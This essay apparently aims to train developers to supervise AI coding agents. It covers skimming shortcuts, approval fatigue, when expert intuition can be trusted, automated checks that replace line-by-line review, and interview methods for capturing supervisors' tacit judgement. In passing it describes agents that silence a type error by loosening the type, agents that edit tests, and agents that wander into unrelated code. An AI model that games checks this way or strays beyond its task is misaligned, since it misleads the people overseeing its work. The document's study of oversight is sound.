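How much a skim catches depends on what the reader has in mind. The signature `deleteInvoice(id)` includes an invoice number but no customer. A reader who has had problems with missing ownership checks will open the function to see whether it verifies who is making the request, while another reader will see a sensible name and move on. Skimming is worst at finding mistakes inside reasonably named functions and things that are missing.

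The same developer also checked that the agent's work matched its stated reasoning and closing summary. This can catch contradictions, but if the agent misunderstood the task at the beginning, all three can be consistent and still wrong. Another interviewee had the agent draw how data moved through a large change. Such a diagram gives a helpful overview if it is accurate, but it can reflect the same misunderstanding.

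The last shortcut is to trust the agent when it uses an unfamiliar programming language or library. This saves the most effort, since the alternative is to learn the language or library. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another admitted that they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know.

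Here the supervisor can't see the failure because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. It tends to come out later, when a colleague who knows Go reads the code or the program behaves strangely under heavy use. Reading every line doesn't help much if the supervisor would accept any line that looks plausible.

One interviewee tried to get around this by giving two different agents the same prompt and trusting the answer more if they agreed. This is better than asking one agent, but both may misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way, and they may share gaps from similar training. Disagreement is probably more useful than agreement, because it shows the supervisor where to ask someone who knows.

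### Approving requests in a hurry

People can become less careful with permission requests when they have to answer many similar ones every day. Of the 107 respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. But only 48% said they generally read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

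Deadlines made this worse. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would test the result and ship it if it worked, without reading anything the agent wrote. This is the shortcut about passing tests again, but here the developer takes it because there isn't time for anything else, without having decided that the tests are good enough.

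People probably describe themselves as more careful than they are. Before switching Claude Code to automatic checks by default, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

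These testers had nothing of their own at risk in an artificial project, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for fewer permission requests. I still find the drop within a session hard to dismiss. It fits an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

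People push back more often on bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, and a plan usually contains more to object to than a command. Even so, a trainer will learn more about someone's judgement from their response to a plan than from their routine approval of permission requests.

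### How attention changes with experience

In Claude Code's usage logs, experienced users approved more actions automatically than new users did, and also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes this to users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The more frequent interruptions may also reflect "more honed instincts" for when to step in.

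The reasons for interrupting support this reading to some extent. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. So about half seem to be responses to a cue. Other interruptions weren't prompted by a problem. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements.

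Anthropic lists other possible explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The tool's old default settings also pushed beginners towards approving each step. Heavy users may also skew the comparison. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published it. Some of the experienced users had reached 750 sessions in that time, or about five a day, and may have supervised differently from the start.

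Interrupting an agent more often isn't in itself a sign of skill. Participants in the Cursor study, nearly all new to the tool, stopped 11% of runs, more than Anthropic's experienced users did. Experts also have less to interrupt when the agent is better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

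### Do these intuitions deserve to be taught?

An expert who stops an agent because something feels wrong may have real skill, or may have been lucky a few times. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out how to tell the difference. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often flawed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. The two men expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

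Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, which supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough for the cue to predict the outcome, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn the connection. Nurses who can tell that a baby is developing an infection meet both conditions reasonably well, but people who predict the price of individual shares don't, however experienced they are.

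An expert's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often comes from how well the available information fits together, even when that information is bad. When an agent's reasoning, summary and code agree, they can feel like three pieces of evidence, but all three may repeat the same mistake.

Whether supervising a coding agent is regular enough depends on where the cue comes from. Some cues come from the program and the work it does. Code that deletes data without checking who owns it was dangerous ten years ago and will still be dangerous when next year's model writes it. A developer who knows how long a project's tests normally take can use that knowledge whichever agent runs them. These cues are about as stable as the ones a nurse relies on.

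Cues about the agent's behavior are much less stable. The interviewee who saw trouble after 30 minutes to an hour was speaking in the summer of 2025. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. What counts as an unusually long run therefore depends on the task and can change within months. Long conversations may well still cause trouble, and developers were still complaining about drift in 2026, but I wouldn't teach the 30-minute figure.

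Users can learn a model's common habits even if it is replaced after a few months. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about 240 hours in three months. That is plenty of time to notice that a model tends to add unnecessary files, but not enough to learn the warning signs of something that happens once in a thousand sessions.

Feedback is the weaker of the two conditions. The supervisor finds out immediately if the code crashes, but may not find out that it lets customers delete each other's invoices until one complains a year later. By then, the supervisor may not remember the diff or why it seemed fine. It takes just as long to find out that a design makes the program hard to change.

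Some of the feedback is misleading. Suppose one command in 500 is dangerous. A supervisor who approves everything without reading will be right 499 times, save hours of work, and feel more justified each time. Kahneman and Klein call environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience "wicked", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

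Stopping an agent on a hunch has a milder version of the same problem. A supervisor who stops every run after 40 minutes never finds out which ones would have succeeded, and so can go on believing in the rule indefinitely. If the agent is working in an isolated copy of the project, the supervisor can easily test the rule by writing down a prediction and letting the run finish.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the subject helps when things go wrong. In the Anthropic analysis that sorted planning from execution decisions, the AI model also rated how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions still ended in a verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. The comparison is partly circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, including whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The comparison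 also can't separate intuition from plain knowledge. Still, it fits the view that cues from the subject matter are the ones worth learning.

I would therefore teach cues about the program and about damaging, irreversible actions without much hesitation. I would also teach cues about an agent's habits, but label them with the model's name and a date, and retest them after each major release. Learners will pick up the four review shortcuts whether or not anyone teaches them, so I would teach how each one fails. Trust in unfamiliar areas is the exception. Supervisors have no basis for intuition there, and should learn to treat the feeling that code "looks legit" as a reason to ask someone else.

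A trainer also has to choose whose intuitions to teach. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and that they have trouble telling which are which. A developer who is excellent at noticing when an agent has strayed from its task may be no better than average at spotting a security hole, and will probably sound equally sure about both.

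## Replacing line-by-line reading with lasting checks

Supervisors take shortcuts in review largely because agents write more code than people can read. One software company shows how quickly that gap can open. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared version.)

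Output per developer doubled after ten months. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

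It is unclear how much harm this did. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code has become to maintain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the pressure there was probably greater than at most companies, but it exists elsewhere too. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

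Some experts have stopped reading most of the code their agents write. They put that effort into automated checks, which are tests, rules and restrictions that software applies to the agent's work.

### A professor who read almost none of the code

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this approach. It studies one of its own authors, a software engineering professor with 16 years of experience in industry and research. Over 12 weeks from March 2026, he used Claude to build a system that makes lecture slides and other documents accessible to people with disabilities, for example by adding descriptions of pictures. New US rules had set a deadline for universities, and he found no mature open-source tool that did the whole job.

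The professor set the goals, the overall design and the criteria for accepting work, and communicated with Claude only through a chat window. He deliberately "inspected almost no agent-produced code" to find out whether quality could hold up without constant reading.

By the end, the project had 18,662 commits (saved changes), or more than 200 a day. The product itself had 420,000 lines of code. Tests, other checks, documentation for the agents, and tools took up another 1.16 million lines, nearly three times as many. He also wrote 88 field notes about events that struck him as important, and the paper's analysis starts from those.

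Davis and colleagues describe his way of working as a loop. Agents produce changes so fast that weaknesses in the project soon show up as failures. The expert decides whether a failure is a one-off mistake or a sign that something is missing from the project's design or checks. If something is missing, he adds it. Later agents have fewer ways to go wrong, and the loop repeats with the next failure.

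Suppose an agent working on the invoicing website leaves out the check for who owns an invoice when it writes the delete function, and a week later another agent leaves out the same check in the download function. A developer who treats these as separate bugs will add a check to each function, but one who sees a shared cause will ask why the program lets any function reach an invoice without naming a customer.

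There are then two ways to deal with the whole class of mistakes. Davis and colleagues call one a control, which detects the mistake after an agent makes it. Here it could be a lint, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, which rejects any invoice lookup without a customer. They call the other architecture, which means changing the design so that the mistake can't happen:

```diff
-  database.run("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id);
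+  customer.invoices.delete(id);
```

The new line can access only the logged-in customer's invoices. If the project also blocks every other route to the invoice table, an agent that doesn't consider ownership at all still can't delete another customer's invoice. Of the professor's 88 notes, 35 were mainly about controls and 20 about architecture.

### Two failures and what replaced them

One of the failures began when the professor had agents check other agents' work. He wrote instructions for an "agent audit crew" to search the code for violations of his rules about the program's structure, such as which parts could use which others.

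This stopped working when the program grew too large for an agent to take in at once, so he divided it into zones and had the crew audit them separately. The audits were expensive and could give different answers on the same code, and the program's structure kept getting worse.

He concluded that the design had no lasting form that an ordinary program could check. So rather than add auditors or improve their instructions, he had the design written down as a catalogue in code, with an entry for each zone listing its folders, the kind of boundary around it and the checks that applied. At first, the auditors used the catalogue only to find where to look. Then, zone by zone, they were replaced by conventional analysis programs that used the catalogue and gave the same answer every time.

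The other failure was that agents started work without knowing which rules applied to the files they were about to change. They made plausible edits that broke a rule, and a check caught the problem when they tried to save, merge or release the work. The agents eventually fixed these errors, but they wasted time and had lost some of the context by the time they began the repair.

The project already contained all the necessary rules. The professor added a step that finds the rules for the files a task will touch and puts them into the agent's instructions before it starts. On the invoicing website, an agent about to change the monthly report would get the rule to use the date printed on the invoice, without forty rules about page layout. The checks stayed in place in case the agent ignored its instructions.

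The second fix depended on the first, because the lookup used the models of the system that he had already built. Other checks were layered. When a failure got past one, he usually added another, and the deepest stack had 14 checks. By the end, the project had 577 custom analyses.

### Recognising which failures matter

Claude wrote the checks, but the professor decided which ones the project needed. Davis and colleagues say each check required him to tell a local defect from a structural failure and propose a remedy, but they don't give a procedure for telling the two apart.

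Repeated failures are the obvious cue to add a lasting check, but a supervisor first has to recognize that two failures are the same kind. A missing ownership check in a delete function and one in a download function may look different in the diffs. In the audit case, the high cost, the inconsistent answers and the eroding structure could have passed for three separate problems. The professor traced all three to the lack of a description of the system, probably because he already knew about model-based software engineering, where such descriptions are standard. A beginner with the same evidence might well have spent a week improving the auditors' prompts.

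This looks like the kind of recognition Kahneman and Klein described, and it was partly tacit, since the professor evidently used some of his concepts before he could state them. He gave four talks about the project during the study. The audiences offered little criticism, but having to explain the work forced him to turn his intuitions into explicit concepts.

Working at this speed may also have helped him learn. In one incident, agents produced several related failures in quick succession, and seeing them together led him to a gap in the design. In ordinary development, these failures would have appeared far apart in time, which gives a developer much worse practice at connecting them.

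This recognition is less certain to remain a human task. Claude didn't suggest such remedies at first, but began to offer plausible ones as examples accumulated in the project. Davis and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and don't report how many of the suggestions were good.

### How far to trust the case

The evidence comes from one person using one set of tools, with nobody for comparison. He is an author of the paper and led the sorting of his own notes into categories, which took 11 rounds. A second author independently re-sorted ten of the incidents and agreed on the broad class of all ten, and on the narrower category of six out of seven. This agreement is good evidence that the labels make sense, but it doesn't test whether the method produces good software.

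The evidence on software quality is thin and comes largely from the checks themselves. The professor converted about 100,000 lines of the website to another programming language in two days, with no defects "observed under the project's checks". However, people who used the system found problems that the checks had missed. Some documents passed standard accessibility checkers even though their meaning had changed, and neither the agents nor the tests had caught this. The professor then replaced the outside checkers with his own, based more closely on the accessibility standard.

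His position was also unusual. He could change any part of the project without asking anyone, whereas a developer in a large company who notices a structural failure may only have permission to patch it. He also worked on this as his main job. According to the paper, his obsessive use of the tools strained his relationships and his body, so trainers shouldn't encourage people to work that way.

A team at OpenAI has worked in a similar way. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. The team initially spent every Friday cleaning up poor code but couldn't keep up. It then wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules and had agents regularly scan for violations. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the account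 shows that the approach isn't limited to one professor. Lopopolo also says the team is still learning where human judgement helps most and how to encode it.

### How long a check stays useful

A lasting check can be narrower than the problem it was meant to solve. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all over six weeks, in a personal collection of job applications, study notes and paperwork. The most common failure was outdated documentation. Each new check stopped the form of this failure it targeted, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. A check on files that had to change together didn't catch wrong totals, and a check on totals didn't catch references to scripts that no longer existed.

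Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then restored earlier versions of the collection and gave agents five of the original tasks again, with and without the fix. Out-of-date totals came back in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Three other failures didn't come back even without their fixes, possibly because the newer model no longer made those mistakes. A written rule about estimating how long tasks take made no difference to an older model. The evidence comes from very few runs and one user, and most of the work wasn't programming.

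Checks can also block harmless work. One meant to stop dangerous commands blocked an edit that only quoted such a command, and it could miss the real command if someone typed it slightly differently. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. As with cues, this makes sense for rules about an agent's habits but not for rules about the program itself.

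### Understanding a system without reading all of it

Most teams haven't gone as far as the professor. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners, mostly senior engineers and team leads, and set the interviews beside a survey of 50 computer science alumni from November and December 2025. They describe "layered supervision", in which three layers share the work:

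- Preventive measures, such as specifications and instruction files, guide the agent before it writes code.
- Executable checks, such as lints and tests, accept or reject the code automatically.
- People judge what the other two can't, such as whether a design will still make sense in two years.

The layers overlap on purpose, because an instruction file works only if the agent follows it. A team may therefore add the same rule to a linter. One interviewee said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting." He meant that a reviewer who keeps making the same comment should turn it into a check and save their attention for questions software can't settle. In the survey, only 13 of the 50 respondents used instruction files or similar, so teams were far from having all three layers in place.

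For the human layer, the same interviewee proposed a standard that the paper calls operational explainability. Someone must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct what it did when needed, but nobody has to understand every line. Logs, diagrams and a clear division into parts make this possible. If a customer's invoice disappears, for example, the developer should be able to find which function removed it and when, even if they have never read that function.

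As in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, the stakes mattered. Another interviewee could accept a short-lived prototype that nobody understood line by line, but not a change that moved a database. A third described a project where understanding fell behind as AI-generated changes built up for months without enough review. The team had to throw away a substantial feature and rewrite it.

Operational explainability is a useful idea, but there is little evidence for it. The interviewee who proposed it and wanted a lint check for every relevant rule became a co-author of the paper. Stolze and Strässle say the themes were fixed before he joined and that the other author checked his quotations. But nobody has measured whether developers who skip most of the code can diagnose it when it breaks.

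### Saving a correction as a skill

The professor turned failures into checks by hand. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to automate part of this in *From Watching to Steering*. They interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents (eight engineers, two product managers and two designers) for 40 minutes each. The users complained that when an agent made a mistake, they had to either let it continue or start again and lose its good work. When they did correct an agent, the correction usually helped only in that session, so they had to repeat it in the next.

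The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram of its steps. In a separate test with 20 people, participants using VibeTrace answered 95% of questions about runs correctly, compared with 76% when they read ordinary text logs, and took less than half as long.

A user can also go back to an earlier step and start a new branch from there. One user was building a meal-suggestion web app, and the agent chose colours and a style he didn't like. He went back to just before the agent started building, which kept the earlier discussion about features, and told it to settle the design with him first. VibeTrace compared the two branches and saved the difference as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads when they are relevant to a task. The skill covers when it applies, what the agent should do differently and how to do it. On a later project, the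 agent asked about the design before building anything.

Agents with skills did only slightly better than agents without them in a benchmark of 20 programming tasks, each run five times. The pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, three more successes in 100 runs, and costs fell by 15.5%. The feedback used to create the skills was simulated. Whenever an agent failed, it got the same advice to look harder for the root cause and make a small fix. The test therefore can't show how much an expert's own corrections would help.

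### What a rule leaves out

A learner who reads the meal app's skill will learn that an agent should ask about design before building, but not how the user knew where to start the new branch. He had to recognise which earlier decisions were worth keeping and where the unwanted ones began, and the agent doesn't need that knowledge to follow the skill.

Ordinary instruction files leave out even more. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular software projects and found instruction files in about a quarter. In a sample classified by an AI model, 74% of the instructions came without a reason. Only 11% of the projects with such files mentioned an incident or other evidence. Yet many rules start with an incident. In the survey for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), 78% of developers said they changed rules mainly to correct AI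 errors, typically by adding a prohibition.

Projects also suffer when their instructions don't include reasons. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the number of instructions in a file more than triples over its lifetime. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people are afraid to delete rules whose purpose they have forgotten. In an experiment with artificial writing tasks, instruction lists maintained by AI models grew to about three times the necessary size without comments, but stayed close to the minimum when each instruction had a comment about the failure that prompted it.

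A trainer can borrow this remedy and add what the learner needs. The expert from the invoicing website might write:

```text
Always look up invoices through the logged-in customer.
# The download page showed someone another customer's invoice.
# I noticed that the function took an invoice number but no customer.
# The delete function had the same gap, so I changed the design.
```

The agent needs only the first line. The line about the download page helps anyone deciding later whether to remove the rule. The last two lines are for learners, because they give the cue and the reason for treating the failure as structural. An expert can write them in a minute while they still remember what happened. Nobody has tested whether such comments help people learn, and an expert may write down a tidy reason that differs from what they noticed at the time.

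Good checks can also make training harder, because a newcomer may never see the failures that taught the expert what to look for. When a lint rejects an agent's code, the agent usually reads the error message and fixes the code itself. OpenAI's team writes repair instructions into those messages. The project's history still contains the code from before each fix, so a trainer can restore it and let the learner find the problem without the check.

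## How to draw out what experts do not say

Experts can write down the reason for a rule only if they are aware of that reason. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* reports that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. Nobody has measured this for people who supervise coding agents, but a trainer who relies on one conversation with an expert should expect to miss a lot.

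Elicitation means using a structured method to get experts to reveal the judgements behind their actions. Watching the expert first helps, because the trainer can then ask about things the expert wouldn't have thought to mention.

### Watching, listening and replaying

A trainer can begin by silently watching two or three ordinary sessions and noting what the expert opens, in what order, when they step in, and when they could have stepped in but didn't. Watching reveals habits, such as going straight to any test the agent has edited, but it doesn't show what the expert was thinking. So few sessions will also probably miss rare events, such as a dangerous action that an agent might try once in 500 commands.

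In the next session, the expert can think aloud. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are currently paying attention to without changing their thinking much, apart from slowing it down. But when people are asked to explain themselves, they may give reasons that played no part in what they did. So when the expert falls silent, the trainer should say "keep talking" and save "why did you do that?" for later.

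Thinking aloud can reveal expectations that never appear on the screen, such as "this should only touch two files". But it misses what experts do without noticing, and it can make the work less natural. To avoid making the work less natural, Feng and colleagues didn't ask their junior engineers to think aloud, and instead collected their code, prompts and later reflections.

A replay is the time to ask experts why they intervened. The trainer records a session and plays it back, preferably the same day, pausing just before each intervention. Useful questions include what the expert was looking at, what they thought the agent would do next, and what would have made them let it continue.

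Suppose an agent was changing the layout of the invoice page, and the expert stopped it when it opened the folder with the payment code. During the replay, the expert says, "It had no business in there." The trainer asks whether the expert would also have stopped it if the task had been about refunds. The expert says no, so the cue was a mismatch between the task and the folder. Without that question, a learner might have concluded that agents should never touch payment code.

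The trainer should also pause at a few moments when the expert did nothing, since deciding to leave an agent alone is part of the skill. A replay still has a serious weakness because the expert knows how the session ended and can construct a sensible reason for their actions afterwards. Showing them somebody else's session can reduce this problem. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, used a similar method. It asked experts to reflect on scenarios of busy but ordinary work, built from earlier observations.

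### Incidents and field notes

Replays only cover what happened on the day of the recording. For rarer events, the trainer has to rely on the expert's memory. The best-known technique is the critical decision method, developed by Gary Klein and colleagues. The interviewer asks the expert for one challenging incident and spends up to two hours on it, according to *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026). Together they work out how the incident unfolded from the expert's point of view, including what the expert noticed, how they interpreted it and what they did.

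A supervisor might describe the day an agent nearly deleted the company's old invoices. The interviewer first establishes the order of events, then returns to each turning point and asks questions such as "What did you know at 2:15 that you hadn't known at 2:10?" and "What else could it have meant?"

In research with nurses, such interviews revealed parts of their expertise that were missing from the existing training materials, and a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate. Other studies found that people described an incident in the same way three and five months later. This consistency suggests that their memories were stable, but they could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

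Incident interviews miss problems the expert never noticed, and they draw out dramatic events more than everyday ones. New interviewers may also struggle to get the expert to think of a suitable incident. *Designing for implementation*, a study of hospital trauma care, used the critical decision method for critical or unusual cases and a different set of interviews for routine work. Someone training supervisors could sensibly do the same.

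Field notes rely less on memory because the expert writes them within minutes of the event. Davis's professor kept 88. A note needs to record only what the agent did and what the expert noticed, expected and did in response. Notes kept over several weeks can show patterns that no single session contains. But experts write down only what they find worth recording, so their most automatic judgements are the least likely to appear.

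### Applied cognitive task analysis

A trainer who has never interviewed an expert needs more structure than the instruction "ask about an incident". Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for working out the mental demands of a job, most of which used to require long training. In the mid-1990s, the US Navy paid Klein's company to develop a version that course designers could learn quickly. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting method, which uses three interviews and a table for combining the answers.

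**The task diagram** takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which ones require the most expertise. For supervising an agent, the steps might be writing the request, checking the plan, following the run, reviewing the diff, dealing with problems and recording lessons. If the expert picks checking the plan and reviewing the diff, the other interviews focus on those. The limit is six steps because the researchers found that breaking each difficult step down again, as an early version did, added complexity with little benefit.

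**The knowledge audit** takes about an hour and covers kinds of skill that tend to separate experts from beginners. The interviewer asks for a real example of each. The questions below adapt the audit's original eight to coding agents.

| Kind of skill | A question for a supervisor |
|---|---|
| Past and future | When did you look at a half-finished run and know where it was heading? |
| Big picture | What do you keep in mind about the whole program while reading one diff? |
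| Noticing | What have you spotted in an agent's work that a newer colleague missed? |
| Job smarts | How do you save time without cutting corners? |
| Improvising | When did you change your plan because you saw a better opportunity? |
| Self-monitoring | How can you tell that you have stopped reading carefully? |
| Anomalies | When did you notice that something was missing? |
| Equipment difficulties | When did the agent or the tests mislead you? |

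After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find the situation hard. The firefighters, for example, explained that to find people in a burning building, an experienced firefighter and their partner both stop, hold their breath and listen. Beginners sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

In **the simulation interview**, the expert works through a difficult scenario and then lists its main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, which cues they are relying on and what mistakes a beginner might make. The scenario can be on paper, since Militello and colleagues were surprised to find that realism mattered little as long as the problem was challenging. Someone training supervisors can more easily use a saved work record that contains a serious mistake.

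The answers then go into a **cognitive demands table**. Its standard columns are the difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. One firefighting row covers where to search after an explosion. Beginners tend to start at the source, because that is the rule for most other incidents. Experts start where they are most likely to find victims, while considering their crew's safety.

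Militello stresses that the three interviews don't form a fixed sequence and that a project can use any of them alone. Other researchers have rewritten the knowledge audit for people who work in teams with machines and used it to study the monitoring of objects in space. This version may be a better starting point for coding agents than the firefighters' version.

There is decent evidence that beginners can use the method. Militello recruited psychology graduate students with no experience of it. Twelve interviewed firefighters, and 11 interviewed the Navy's electronic warfare technicians. Raters who didn't know which interview group a student was in judged that, after a six-hour workshop, students could draw out relevant, accurate information about how the experts thought and turn it into training materials. The study didn't test whether people trained with those materials performed better.

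Some Navy instructors believed that sailors learn this kind of skill on the ship, and that writing it down would produce a list of procedures with little relevance to the job. That is a risk if the trainer keeps the table and discards the examples behind it.

### How five engineers chose one task

In the first phase of their study, Feng and colleagues used this method to interview five senior software engineers, all US-based men aged 28 to 46 with 5 to 13 years of experience. Each spent 40 minutes breaking a task from his field into steps, naming the hardest judgements, and saying where AI would help most and where it would be most dangerous.

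| Engineer | Task | A judgement he called hardest | Where he thought AI was most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Debugging | Understanding the rare ways a service can fail | Describing normal behaviour and spotting departures from it |
| S2 | New feature | Knowing what can go wrong across the system | Understanding the system as a whole |
| S3 | New feature | Deciding how to measure success before building anything | Writing the first version, where AI may produce quick, brittle fixes |
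| S4 | New feature | Documenting the work so that others can follow it | Taking over the engineer's own understanding |
| S5 | Debugging | Knowing which causes to rule out | Recognising the underlying problem |

Most of these answers are too general to teach from. A junior told to understand the rare ways a service can fail won't know what to look at. S5's answers also seem to conflict. He considered AI dangerous early in debugging because it fails to identify the underlying problem, but most helpful at the end for pinpointing the root cause. He may well have had a sensible distinction in mind, and replaying one of his debugging sessions would be a good way to find it.

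The researchers next turned the engineers' examples into possible exercises. One researcher, a working software engineer, removed company details, merged similar examples and added solutions the senior engineers had mentioned. All five senior engineers then rated each exercise in a survey and could suggest changes. This step borrows from the Delphi method, in which experts judge one another's anonymous contributions and move towards agreement.

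Four engineers rated the winning exercise 4 for its importance in showing tacit knowledge, and one rated it 5. The exercise was a web application for administrators that froze without an error message. It had three bugs: one sent certain web addresses to the wrong place, one made a page redraw itself endlessly, and one loaded pages twice. Because there was no error message to paste into an AI tool, a person had to watch how the application behaved and form a theory. Ten junior engineers later tried to repair it with an agent.

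The ratings kept the researchers' own preferences out of the exercise, but they don't prove that the exercise separates experts from beginners. Testing that would have required some seniors to attempt it too. Relying on agreement also means that a brilliant observation only one engineer understands will get a poor average score. The interviews were mostly about debugging and building features, so a trainer who wants to know about supervision should make that the task from the start, for example "decide whether to accept this agent's change".

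### One row, filled in

One of the seniors, S3, gave an example that fits supervision well. He warned that if someone tells an agent to "fix this type error", it will happily "relax the type", and a novice might simply accept that. A type error is a complaint, raised before the program runs, that a piece of code may receive the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. On the invoicing website, the agent's fix might look like this:

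```diff
-  total: number;
+  total: any;
```

The complaint disappears because the invoice total can now be any type of value. If the totals arrive as text, the program will add 120 and 30 and get 12030.

The row below rearranges the columns of the cognitive demands table for supervisors. The situation and the beginner's error come from S3. The cue and the judgement are plausible reconstructions that a trainer would need to check with him.

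| Situation | Cue | Judgement | Likely beginner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asked the agent to fix a type error, and the error is gone. | The diff loosens the rule about what data is allowed and leaves the source of the data alone. | The agent has silenced the warning without fixing the fault. Send it back to find where the wrong data comes from. | Accepting the change because the error message has disappeared |

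A good row shows the learner where to look, which a warning like "Be careful with type errors" doesn't do. The row should also come with the original diff and a case in which loosening the type was the right fix. Without that case, learners will start rejecting every change that loosens a type.

### Comparing several experts

A table from one expert contains that person's blind spots. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* recommends interviewing at least three or four experts. If, for example, each expert recalled a random 30% of what they do, one would cover 30%, three about 66%, and four about 76%. Real experts probably forget many of the same things, so the true coverage would be lower, and a fifth or sixth interview would help less than this calculation predicts.

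The best way to compare experts is to have each one review the same saved session alone and write down where they would step in and why, before anyone discusses it. If three of four would stop the agent at the same point for the same reason, the trainer has a good candidate for a lesson. If they would stop it at the same point for different reasons, there may be several cues, or the experts may be responding to something none of them has named.

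Disagreement about the action is useful too. One expert may send back a change that another would repair by hand, and both may be right. Learners should know that before a trainer marks one answer as wrong. Comparing experts' answers can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the trainer should also find out what happened to the code afterwards.

### Letting a language model find the pattern

All these interviews take time and depend on experts being able to explain what they know. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried having a language model infer experts' knowledge from their behaviour. They studied maths tutoring for first to fifth graders, not programming.

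The researchers gave 320 short tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. The model wrote out the steps that expert teachers seemed to follow. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that an earlier study had developed from cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors.

They then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and randomly gave them one of four guides or no guide. Each of the 456 people in the final sample replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of experts replying to the same mistakes.

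| Guide the novices received | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The model's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| The model's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three-step framework | 0.43 |
| The model's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

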